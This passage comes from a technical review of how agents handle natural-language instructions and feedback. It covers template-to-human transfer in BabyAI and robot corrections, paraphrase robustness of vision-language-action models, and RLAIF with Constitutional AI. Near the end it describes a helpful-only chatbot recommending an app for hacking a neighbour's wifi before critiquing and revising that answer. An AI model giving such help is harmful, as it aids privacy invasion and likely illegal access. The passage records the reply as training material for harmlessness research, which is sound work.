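| Frozen BERT, outputs averaged | 99 | 57 | 49 |
| Frozen BERT plus a trained layer | 99 | 47 | 43 |
| Frozen BERT plus a trained layer, typing errors in training | 98 | 70 | 70 |
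| People | Not tested | Not tested | 69 |

A program generated the typing errors by replacing one character in a hundred with one from a neighbouring key. Training with these errors mattered about as much as pretraining. An agent with no pretraining that was trained with some typing errors did better on human commands than the agent that averaged BERT's outputs, although it did very poorly with synonyms. Many of the human commands evidently used familiar nouns but were badly typed.

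More surprisingly, training on commands with errors raised success on error-free commands with two synonyms from 47% to 70%. Meaningless variation seems to stop an agent from depending on the templates' exact form, which may be part of why Xi and colleagues' paraphrases helped.

Hill and colleagues argue that 70% is close to the highest score possible, because some commands were ambiguous or named the wrong object. The human score comes from a small test with five people, so the tie is approximate. The best agent also matched people at the simpler task of finding a named object, scoring 76% to their 75%. But the writers in the putting task had only one thing to say, which could always be expressed with a template. The experiment shows that an agent can cope with human wording when the content is the same as in training.

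Marzoev and colleagues gave their writers more freedom. Crowd workers watched videos of an agent in BabyAI and wrote about 5,000 instructions that would make a robot do the same. For a task that BabyAI describes as "put a yellow box next to a gray door", one worker wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door". An encoder can deal with "block" for "box". "Top door" is harder because BabyAI's sentences give locations relative to the agent, such as "on your left". The phrase also describes the grid as the worker saw it in the video, whereas the agent sees only a patch of cells in front of it.

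These are the success rates with human instructions:

| Method | Human instructions in training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BabyAI agent | None | 56% |
| The same, reading BERT embeddings | None | 54% |
| Projection | None | 59% |
| Projection that also matches noun phrases | None | 63% |
| Standard agent, then fine-tuned | 2,048 | 59% |

Giving the agent BERT embeddings made it slightly worse. Marzoev and colleagues think the agent overfitted to the few embeddings that occur in BabyAI's small vocabulary. So even a pretrained encoder that embeds sentences sensibly doesn't guarantee transfer, because the policy can still learn patterns specific to the templates. Projection avoids this problem by giving the policy only sentences of the kind it trained on.

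Matching noun phrases helped because the embedding of a whole sentence can fail to capture which colour goes with which object. For example, "Go through the yellow door and pick up the red ball" has nearly the same embedding as the sentence with the colours swapped. The improved version did better than fine-tuning on 2,048 human examples. It still failed more than a third of the time, although some of those failures may be due to the difficulty of the task rather than the language.

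### When the agent is a language model

Those experiments used small policies and encoders from around 2018. A large language model can already recognise that "box" may refer to a block, so training it on templates might be enough. *From Templates to Natural Language* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) tests this with a building task. The model receives instructions for arranging coloured washers, nuts, screws and bridges on an eight-by-eight board, and writes code that places them. A simulator runs the code and checks the result against the target.

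Seven models were fine-tuned on template instructions for 2,240 boards, then tested on instructions that people had written. On simple boards, where no arrangement repeats, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 11% to 78%. On boards with repeated objects, its accuracy rose only from 7% to 15%, and the best of the seven models reached 25%. A single annotator, who spent about 30 hours rebuilding 260 boards from the same instructions, got 98% of the simple ones and 76% of the others right. About a quarter of the instructions for repeated objects may therefore have been too unclear for anyone to follow, but the best model still scored 51 percentage points below the annotator on those boards.

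Part of the gap comes from the boards themselves. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also trained Llama on one type of board at a time and tested it on that type with both kinds of wording. The table includes two models that they didn't fine-tune:

| Builder | Simple boards, templates | Simple boards, human | Repeated objects, templates | Repeated objects, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned | 100% | 69% | 59% | 13% |
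| GPT-4o | 56% | 17% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87% | 43% | 86% | 25% |
| Person | Not tested | 98% | Not tested | 76% |

Llama failed on about two in five of the boards with repeated objects even when it read templates. But GPT-4o built all of those boards from templates and only 31% of them from human instructions, so the human language clearly causes some failures too. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are probably out of date, though the kinds of error are more likely to last.

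With template instructions, the most common error was a mismatch in the pieces. With human instructions for repeated objects, ambiguous references and hierarchical instructions caused most of the problems. The paper's example of a simple board shows how people's references differ from a template's. The template reads "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column." The person wrote "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge." Any decent encoder can handle the change from "place" to "add". The words "below the right side of the bridge" are familiar too, but the reader has to find the bridge, work out which cell its right half covers, and go down one row, whereas the template gives the row and column directly. If the board has four bridges, the reader must also decide which one the writer meant. An instruction such as "make a staircase" doesn't mention the individual pieces at all.

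Embeddings show the same divide. Chalamalasetti and colleagues used Sentence-BERT to compare each human instruction with the template for the same board, and report a typical similarity of 0.98 for simple boards and 0.62 for those with repeated objects. They print identical figures for the median and the range, so one of the two must be wrong. More paraphrases of the templates wouldn't close this gap, because rewording "2nd row, 2nd column" adds ways to state coordinates but gives the model no practice in working out a position from "the bridge".

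People have even more reason to write this way when they give feedback. Someone watching a BabyAI agent might type "you did the same thing at the other door". None of McCallum and colleagues' 22 templates mentions an earlier action, so an encoder can't match this sentence to a template with the same meaning.

Fine-tuning on templates can also make a model worse at other tasks. Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested the same models on a task in which people describe how to tidy household objects. For unfamiliar objects, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B improved from 82% to 95% after the template training, but the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 55% to zero. The researchers suspect overfitting. The smaller model may have been writing board-building code instead. If so, it failed because its answers were in the wrong form, not because it misunderstood the descriptions.

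### Corrections that people typed

Tests with robot corrections come closer to feedback, because a correction responds to something the robot has done or plans to do. In *LATTE*, Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022) trained a network to revise a robot's planned path in response to a comment such as "Go slower when next to the fragile glasses". A program generated all 100,000 of their examples from a small bank of phrases. Like the agents above, the network relied on frozen encoders to handle wording outside that bank.

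Ten users then typed their own corrections to five paths each, and 48% of what they typed contained words absent from training. The users judged the results as follows:

| Corrections | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary from the training data | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Users' own words | 46% | 30% | 24% |

Bucker and colleagues count only the "worse" results as failures, which seems generous. A person's correction hasn't worked if the path is no better afterwards, and by that standard the network failed slightly more than half the time.

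Unfamiliar words may not be the main reason. *ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested the same network on the network's own synthetic data, including the examples it had trained on. The network changed the path in the right direction 93% of the time for corrections such as "move left", but only 53% of the time for corrections about distance from an object, which is about the same as guessing. It had apparently not learned to tell "closer" from "further away" even in its own templates.

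They then measured the similarity between these sentences using a sentence encoder from the Sentence-BERT family, the same kind that Xi and colleagues' agents use. Compared with "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat", the version with "closer" had a similarity of 0.91, and a version that began "Walk a lot further away" had a similarity of 0.90.

The sentence with the opposite meaning is at least as close as the one with nearly the same meaning. This matters more for feedback than for most instructions, because so much feedback depends on opposites, such as better or worse, more or less, and one direction or the other. This closeness doesn't fully explain the network's errors, since the network also went wrong when Yow and colleagues moved the object or changed the original path without changing the sentence.

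Their own system uses a form of projection. It matches the correction to a phrase from a short list, such as "Stay away from {obj}", and a hand-written function then changes the path. In a simulated study with 15 people, the system handled 88% of 225 corrections properly, compared with 56% for the earlier network. The researchers had supplied 135 of the corrections, and the participants made up the other 90. If all the failures were among those 90, the system failed on 30% of them.

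The 27 failures had these causes:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No template has this meaning | 12 | "Move below the fridge" |
| Two corrections in one sentence | 10 | "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup" |
| Matched to the wrong template | 5 | "Stay further away from the pineapple", matched to "Stay close to pineapple" |

Only the last five are failures to understand wording, and adding a few phrases to the list fixed them, at least for the sentences that had gone wrong. In the other 22 cases, the person wanted something that a single template couldn't express. The system can warn the user when no phrase reaches the similarity threshold of 0.6, but that offers little protection against opposites that score 0.91.

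Another way to separate opposites is to train the language encoder on the robot's behaviour instead of freezing it. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, start with two robot paths, A and B, and a phrase $l$ that describes how B differs from A. Training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi_l^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big),$$

where $\psi_l$ is the embedding of the phrase, $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the embeddings of the paths, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If "move higher" describes the change from A to B, then "move lower" describes the change from B to A. The loss therefore pushes the two phrases in opposite directions, however many words they share.

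GPT-3.5 expanded short hand-written lists of training phrases to more than 600 sentences for each of two simulated robots. On sentences and paths held out of training, the embeddings pointed in the right direction 85% of the time for one robot and 83% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the encoder worked better than freezing it, although Hill and colleagues had feared the opposite for their agent.

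Yang and colleagues also tested the method with people and a real robot. Users rated the results 23.9% higher on average than those of a method that learned from preference labels. This is good evidence that people's comments are more useful than preference labels. But both methods relied on people, so the comparison can't show how much learning language from synthetic phrases hurt the robot's performance.

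### Human feedback in 2026

More recent work tends to use a large language model to interpret the sentence, so the robot never has to learn the language itself. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a person telling a robot "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The robot keeps a list of features that matter for the task, such as its distance from certain objects. GPT-4o checks whether the list already covers the complaint and, if it doesn't, writes code for a new feature, the distance from the laptop. It can then broaden the feature to all electronics and remove others that no longer seem relevant. Demonstrations determine how much weight each feature gets.

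The experiments included a real robot and corrections that people phrased in their own way. The method earned more reward than alternatives that could only add features or only remove them. It could in principle handle "Move below the fridge", since GPT-4o can write a feature that nobody had listed. But it avoids the problem of transfer from templates rather than solving it, and GPT-4o may misinterpret the person.

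An agent can also understand a comment without being able to use it. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found that leading language models had difficulty using corrections on hard reasoning problems. Training on feedback about maths problems improved this and also helped with coding, puzzles and mazes. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested thirteen open-weight models as both students and teachers, and separated the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying again. How much a student improved depended more on its own ability to use feedback than on which model wrote it. The teachers were all language models, so the experiment doesn't show how the same students would do with comments from people.

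## How many phrasings are enough?

The people in the tests above often wrote things that no template covers, so wording and content changed together. Controlled paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning fixed, so researchers can ask how many versions of a sentence an agent must train on before it can handle an unfamiliar one.

Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Researchers usually build one by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

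VLAs often train on instructions with very little variety in wording. LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, has one fixed instruction per task, and developers commonly train and test on the same strings, so the results don't show how well a VLA handles other phrasings. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that the VLA OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time on one group of ten tasks with the original instructions, but only 47.6% of the time with paraphrases.

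### From one template to 48

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the number of phrasings directly in *In-Context VLA*. Their system adds short descriptions of the scene to the robot's input at key moments, such as when the gripper opens or closes. An object detector finds the relevant objects in the camera image, a depth estimator estimates how near each one is, and the robot's position readings show where the gripper is. A program then puts the results into words. The policy trains only to predict actions, so it learns to use the descriptions but not to write them.

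The program can express one set of facts in many ways, such as "The mug is 42 px right and 44 px below the gripper" or "The white mug lies lower-right, slightly farther on the table". The program varies the synonyms, the point of view, the length and the way it gives positions and depths. A language model helped expand the lists of synonyms, but the new synonyms sometimes changed a sentence's meaning. A simple parser therefore turns each sentence back into numbers and discards it if they differ too much from the original facts. This check removed 3–4% of the language model's candidates, typically because a new synonym had reversed a relation such as "behind". The same kind of check could filter a pool of feedback paraphrases.

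Yang and colleagues retrained the policy with 1, 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 templates per set of facts. With the original instructions, success was near its ceiling after very few templates. With unfamiliar paraphrases and synonyms, it kept rising until about 24 and then levelled off. The paper gives exact scores for two of these policies:

| Templates per set of facts | Original instructions | Paraphrased instructions | Drop |
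|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.8% | 77.2% | 18.6 points |
| 24 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 2.8 points |

Anyone who had tested only the original wording would have concluded that one template was almost enough.

The figure of 24 may not apply to feedback, because these templates describe a scene and don't judge what the robot did. They also differ in more than wording, since the longer versions include facts that the shorter ones omit. If the figure did apply, the pools of 70 to 200 rewordings that Xi and colleagues used would be several times larger than necessary. The paper that gives the figure also defines it in two ways, as 24 sentences per set of facts and as 24 templates per combination of styles, and the second definition would make a much larger pool.

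The training varied the wording of the scene descriptions, but the test reworded the instructions. Yang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the policy learned to interpret language instead of memorising it. A simpler possibility is that the policy learned synonyms from the descriptions, which call the same object a "mug" and a "cup". That could help when a reworded instruction swaps one word for the other.

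Other projects choose a number without testing alternatives. *The Lie We Tell* (2026) uses four instructions per task for a real robot and draws one at random for each training episode. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) uses 20 paraphrases of each of 40 instructions. Removing the paraphrases lowered success on reworded instructions by 12.3 points and did not affect results on six tests that didn't involve language.

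### Policies that trained on paraphrases and still failed

INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated robot tasks, gives a less encouraging picture. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, used it to compare two versions of a VLA called $\pi_0$, one of which had trained on paraphrased instructions. They then changed the instructions in three ways. They used a less common verb, replaced an object's name with a description (such as "a purple object" for an eggplant), or added a negation about an irrelevant object. The table shows success rates before and after each change:

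| Change | No paraphrases in training | Paraphrases in training |
|---|---|---|
| Different verb | 47.6% → 38.5% | 56.6% → 45.1% |
| Description instead of a name | 59.8% → 43.1% | 70.5% → 41.3% |
| Added negation | 46.5% → 22.2% | 55.2% → 33.0% |

Paraphrase training raised five of the six scores, but the drops remained, and one grew from 16.7 to 29.2 points.

Only the change of verb is strictly a controlled paraphrase. To follow "a purple object", the robot has to find something purple, and a negation adds content. With a new verb, most of the paraphrase-trained policy's 11.5-point drop came from one of the four tasks, putting a spoon on a towel. That policy's gripper came within five centimetres of the right object in 98.6% of episodes with either verb, while the other policy's rate fell from 99.0% to 88.9%. Paraphrase training therefore seems to have solved object selection, but the new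 verb still disrupted the movements that followed.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, searched for small edits with large effects. $\pi_0$ succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", but 8% of the time without "purple". On another task, adding "purple" lowered success by 30 points. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points.

These swings are the extremes from a deliberate search, so they don't show how much an ordinary paraphrase hurts performance. They also come from the same paraphrase-trained version of $\pi_0$ that Fang and colleagues tested, so the two papers give evidence about only one policy. Neither paper varied the number of paraphrases, so more might have helped. Watts and Cui found that paraphrase training raised this policy's success on naturally worded requests by about a fifth. They also cite a multilingual study in which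 training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the sensitivity to wording.

### Too little variety, or a fault in the policy?

One explanation is that these policies have seen too few phrasings, which would mean developers should add more. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who trained two copies of OpenVLA further on the same demonstrations, one with paraphrased instructions and the other, as a control, with the original instructions. Switching to a paraphrase then raised success by 2.0 points for the copy trained on paraphrases and lowered it by 32.0 points for the control. The improvement took about an hour of training and extended to phrasings the model had not been trained on.

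A policy could also become insensitive to rewording by ignoring its instructions. Li and colleagues checked for this by giving the policy the instruction for a different task in the same scene, and found that it relied on instructions as much as before. They also found it hard to guarantee that paraphrases keep the same meaning. One author judged that 78 of the 240 test paraphrases changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. The results didn't change much when they analyzed only the paraphrases judged equivalent.

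The rival diagnosis is that the policy encodes the meaning of a paraphrase but fails to turn it into the right actions. Yin and Zhang (2026) argue for this in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their evidence comes mainly from VLA-Adapter, in which a language model passes its output to a separate action network. VLA-Adapter succeeds 98.2% of the time on ten LIBERO tasks with their original instructions, but 46.8% of the time on LIBERO-Para, which contains 4,092 rewordings of those instructions.

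Yin and Zhang first compared the action that VLA-Adapter chose for a paraphrase with its actions for all ten original instructions in the same situation. The closest match was the right task 67.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They then ran a paraphrase and its original side by side and replaced the language model's output for the paraphrase with its output for the original, which raised success from 60% to 96%.

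Output from the original instruction would produce the right movements even if the model had completely misunderstood the paraphrase, so that replacement doesn't show that the model understood it. A third experiment avoids this problem. Using eight tasks, Yin and Zhang identified 32 directions in which the model's output for paraphrases differs from its output for originals. They then removed the components in those directions from the output for two other tasks. This added no information about the right task, yet success rose from 55% to 90%. Removing 32 random directions didn't bring the policy's actions any closer to the original ones. The sample was only 20 episodes, but the result suggests that the meaning was present in the output and that a systematic shift caused by the rewording was interfering with it.

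The remedy this diagnosis implies is to change the design. Yin and Zhang pass the instruction through T5, a frozen text encoder that never sees the camera image, and retrain the action network from scratch. In VLA-Adapter and the smaller SmolVLA, the original language input receives only the fixed sentence "perform the task." These are the success rates on LIBERO-Para, with no paraphrases in this training:

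| Model | Original design | With T5 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 73.6% | 75.6% |

When VLA-Adapter received T5's output but also kept its usual instruction, it reached only 47.3%, because it still relied on the instruction, which was the less stable input. The newer $\pi_{0.5}$ gained little because it already handled paraphrases fairly well. Yin and Zhang attribute this robustness to its large and varied training data. T5 also learned from a lot of varied text, so the new design still depends on variety but gets it from ordinary text instead of robot demonstrations.

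Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, come closest to testing the two remedies against each other, because they trained two designs on the same paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 27,222 paraphrases of 231 instructions, or about 118 each. After fine-tuning on them, SmolVLA succeeded 36.5% of the time on LIBERO-Para, up from about 8%. In CoBoVLA, a text encoder first turns the instruction into a short set of codes, and is trained to give all paraphrases of an instruction the same codes. The rest of the system receives only the codes, so two phrasings with the same codes lead to the same behaviour. CoBoVLA succeeded 78.5% of the time on the same episodes.

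Some of that 42-point gap reflects general skill, since CoBoVLA also did better with the original instructions (91.4% against 82.8%). But that difference leaves most of the gap unexplained, which suggests that 118 phrasings per instruction can be too few for one design and nearly enough for another. Reading the instruction was still CoBoVLA's weak point. It succeeded 91.0% of the time when the encoder produced the right codes and 27.2% of the time when it didn't.

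### Why two paraphrase tests can disagree

Training on paraphrases removed OpenVLA's entire drop in performance in Li and colleagues' test, but SmolVLA still failed most of the time on LIBERO-Para after training on 118 phrasings per instruction. These results come from different models and different tests. Li and colleagues' paraphrases leave every reference to an object unchanged. In LIBERO-Para, 870 paraphrases change only the wording of the action, 259 change only the wording of an object, and 2,963 change both. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of OpenVLA, loses about 33 points on LIBERO-Para but only 10.4 on Li and colleagues' paraphrases of the same ten instructions. A pool that varies only verbs and sentence structure might therefore look large enough but still not prepare an agent for new object names, such as "dish" for "plate".

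LIBERO-Para also comes with a score called PRIDE, which gives more weight to paraphrases that are further from the original:

$$\text{PRIDE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i y_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the robot succeeds with paraphrase $i$ and 0 if it fails, and $d_i$ measures how far the paraphrase departs from the original in its keywords and structure. Results for ParaVLA, a small model that Yin and Zhang built to keep language and vision separate, show how much this distance matters. The model succeeded 92% of the time with the original instructions and 91% with one simple paraphrase of each. Across all of LIBERO-Para, its success rate was 72.5% and its PRIDE score was 66.9.

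Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released robot models on LIBERO-Para and on the reworded instructions in another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus:

| Model | LIBERO-Plus, reworded instructions | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.1% | 70.5% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.9% | 74.3% |
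| FastWAM | 67.0% | 51.2% |

Cosmos Policy ranked second on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para, while GR00T-N1.7 rose from fifth to third. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. This figure is imprecise because it covers only six models, and Cosmos Policy was second by just 0.05 points. The difference in difficulty is clearer, since every model scored 9 to 19 points lower on LIBERO-Para.

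The choice of tasks may explain part of this difference. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Para share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. LIBERO-Plus draws on four groups of tasks, and in some of them the robot can infer the task from the scene. Li and colleagues found that paraphrases lowered the success rates of two of the stronger policies only on the group that LIBERO-Para uses. A test of a feedback pool would similarly need to check that the agent uses its feedback, because an agent that ignores feedback will do equally well however someone words it.

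### Rewriting the sentence instead of retraining the policy

A third option is to translate unfamiliar wording into wording that the policy handles well. Marzoev and colleagues' projection did this by choosing the template with the closest embedding. Watts and Cui instead measured which phrasings worked, scoring 5,453 combinations of task and phrasing on $\pi_0$. They then had a Claude model summarise the results as 10 to 20 rules, such as replacing "onto" with "on" and keeping "plate" instead of "dish". Before each episode, a language model rewrites the instruction once according to the rules.

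They tested this on 12 tasks that had not been used to make the rules. On 363 human-written requests, success rose from 23.0% to about 28% when Claude rewrote the requests using the rules. Rewriting without the rules achieved a little under half of that gain, and it lowered success with the tasks' original instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, although there were only 12 of these.

The method also raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on LIBERO from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from the policy's training, but made no difference on others. A few substitutions had very large effects. The policy turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when the instruction called it a "hot plate". About nine of the 200 test phrases used "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner", and changing those words to "stove" raised success on these phrases by 45 points.

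It might seem easier to give the policy several paraphrases at once and take a consensus. Li and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA and explain why it does little. Suppose that paraphrase $k$ leads to the action $A_k = a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is the right action, $b_k$ is a consistent error caused by the wording, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise. The expected squared error of the average of $K$ such actions is

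$$\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2.$$

More paraphrases shrink the second term, but they shrink the first term only if the consistent errors cancel out. For OpenVLA, these errors mostly didn't cancel out. Generating actions from three paraphrases and choosing the most central one gave a success rate of 53.2%, compared with 47.6% for a single paraphrase and 85.6% for the original instruction.

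Rewriting is less practical for feedback than for instructions. Watts and Cui's method takes about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model, which is acceptable once before an episode but not after every movement. Projection is much faster, but the tests of robot corrections showed that the closest match to "further away" can be a sentence containing "closer".

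## How does reinforcement learning from AI feedback relate to this?

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the agent's outputs and the agent receives a number. The wording of feedback doesn't matter here because the agent doesn't read any. McCallum and colleagues still likened RLAIF to model-written feedback because neither needs a person to label each example.

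### From two outputs to a reward

In one of the two failed BabyAI episodes from the start of this report, the agent drops the ball one cell short of the box, and in the other it keeps walking into a wall. Both score 0. A language model given a description of each could easily identify the better one, and RLAIF turns that judgement into a reward. The steps below follow *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which applied them to summaries and chatbot replies. The numbers are invented.

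A program puts both attempts into a prompt, numbered 1 and 2, and asks which is better. It then looks up the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the model assigns to the answers "1" and "2", and converts them into a preference:

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}.$$

Suppose the attempt with the ball comes first, and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.05, with the rest spread over other words. Then $p = 0.60/0.65 \approx 0.92$. Models are often biased toward whichever output comes first or last, so the program queries the model again with the order reversed. If the attempt with the ball now gets 0.57 against 0.08, its share is 0.88. The average of the two shares, 0.90, is the preference label. It is called a soft label because it records the model's confidence as well as its choice.

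The next step is to train a reward model, a network that gives any single attempt a score $r$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that attempt A beats attempt B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training reduces the gap between this probability and the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

If the reward model starts with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, it predicts a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.52. Training on this pair alone would widen the difference between the scores until the prediction reached 0.90, which happens when the difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. Scores of 1.6 and −0.6 would give that prediction, and so would 101.6 and 99.4, because the prediction depends only on the difference. In practice, the reward model fits thousands of pairs at once and can then score attempts that the language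 model never compared.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\, r(y \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the output for the prompt $x$, and the second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. Without it, the policy could start producing strange outputs that the reward model happens to score highly. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05.

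So the agent with the ball gets 1.6 instead of 0. That improves on a sparse reward, but the agent can't tell from the number that the ball was one cell short. It can only find that out by trying other endings and seeing which score better.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the language model may well have given a reason for its preference. In the prompts that worked best for summaries, the model first explains which summary is better, and the program adds this explanation to the prompt before asking for a choice. Adding this step to the basic prompt raised the model's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. The explanation is close to what this report calls model-written feedback, except that the policy never receives it.

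### Scoring one output at a time

A reward model learns from outputs of the starting policy, so it can become unreliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving it out. In their direct version, the language model rates each new output from 1 to 10 during training, and the program takes the average weighted by probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x).$$

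If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 4, 0.5 to 6 and 0.3 to 7, the weighted average is 5.9, which the program rescales to lie between −1 and 1. With the same small model as judge, people preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the reward-model version 60% of the time. Direct scoring takes more computation, because the judge has to score every output the policy produces in training, whereas with a reward model it labels one batch of pairs in advance.

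### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, then asked people to compare them with each other and with the starting model. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which people may prefer for their length alone, so the table also gives estimates adjusted for length:

| Comparison (how often people preferred the first) | Summaries | Adjusted | Helpful replies | Adjusted |
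|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels, and 64% from the starting model. AI labelling also cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

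The labels also look accurate. The largest labeller agreed with the human choice on 78.0% of summary pairs, while earlier work had put agreement between people at 73–77%. That comparison favours the model, however, because the summary test included only pairs where the human annotator had been confident. The smallest labeller agreed on only 62.7%. When the order was reversed, it still chose the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the largest.

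Those were 2023 models, and newer results vary a good deal by task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and human annotators judged whether chatbot replies showed particular undesirable behaviours. The kappa between the model and people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.5's agreement with people judging suggestions for improving user interfaces was 0.59, compared with 0.72 between experts. The earlier GPT-5.4 approved too many suggestions, with a false positive rate of 43%. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) found that leading models disagreed substantially with each other on questions of privacy, and that showing them human annotations for the same prompt brought their judgements closer to each other and to carefully checked labels.

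Collecting more AI labels helps with random errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) found circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in 5–9% of evaluations, and attributed most of them to chance. A program can filter out comparisons that contradict the rest, but not a bias that all the comparisons share. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an output and the human one. Measuring that difference requires some human labels, so the framework combines a small set of them with a large set of AI labels.

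Lee and colleagues found no benefit from simply mixing human and AI labels, but later methods do better by choosing which examples people label. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on AI labels, then looks for pairs where the model disagrees with the label it was trained on. These labels are likely to be wrong, since the reward model has mostly learned from the easy cases that the AI labelled correctly. People relabel some of the pairs, the program automatically flips the labels most likely to be wrong, and the cycle repeats. On two standard datasets, this matched fully human labelling with 6–7% of the annotation work.

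*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did something similar on a much larger scale. People verified a small set of preferences under a strict protocol, and language models labelled new pairs with similar verified examples in the prompt. This produced 26 million selected pairs. A reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, averaged 70.9 across seven tests, about the same as GPT-4o acting as a judge (70.4), and one with 8 billion reached 79.3 or higher. GPT-4o is old now, but a small amount of careful human labelling evidently helped a lot.

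### What the policy gets, and what it loses

RLAIF and generated language feedback both avoid labelling by hand, but they use the resulting judgements differently. McCallum and colleagues contrast their method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which feedback reaches the policy through a reward model and the learning usually happens in a separate, later stage. Their agents receive each message directly during their main training. The same contrast applies to RLAIF.

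Numerical feedback is useful because any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it, the policy doesn't need to understand language, and a trained policy needs no commentary when it is in use. The problems with paraphrases and opposites from the last two sections don't arise for the policy, though the judge still has to read correctly. Discarding the words also doesn't always hurt learning much. In *FOSSIL*, numbers and sentences from the same coded checks helped BabyAI agents about equally. But the agents received those numbers at every step, and a preference between two whole episodes gives much less information about which action to change.

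### Critiques first, labels second

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of feedback in one system. They wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without collecting human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles for each of two stages.

In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The program then prompts the chatbot to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the chatbot writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, the program prompts it to rewrite the answer accordingly. The program repeats this critique and revision four times with principles chosen at random, then trains a model on the revised answers.

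The critiques are natural-language feedback, but the new model is trained only on the original prompts and the revisions, so the reasons in a critique affect it only if they change the revision. Bai and colleagues tested whether the critiques were needed by having the chatbot revise its answers without them. Small models did better with critiques, but large ones did about as well without them. Many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers.

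The second stage is RLAIF. The new model writes two replies to each prompt, and a language model chooses the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. These 182,831 AI comparisons are combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a single reward model.

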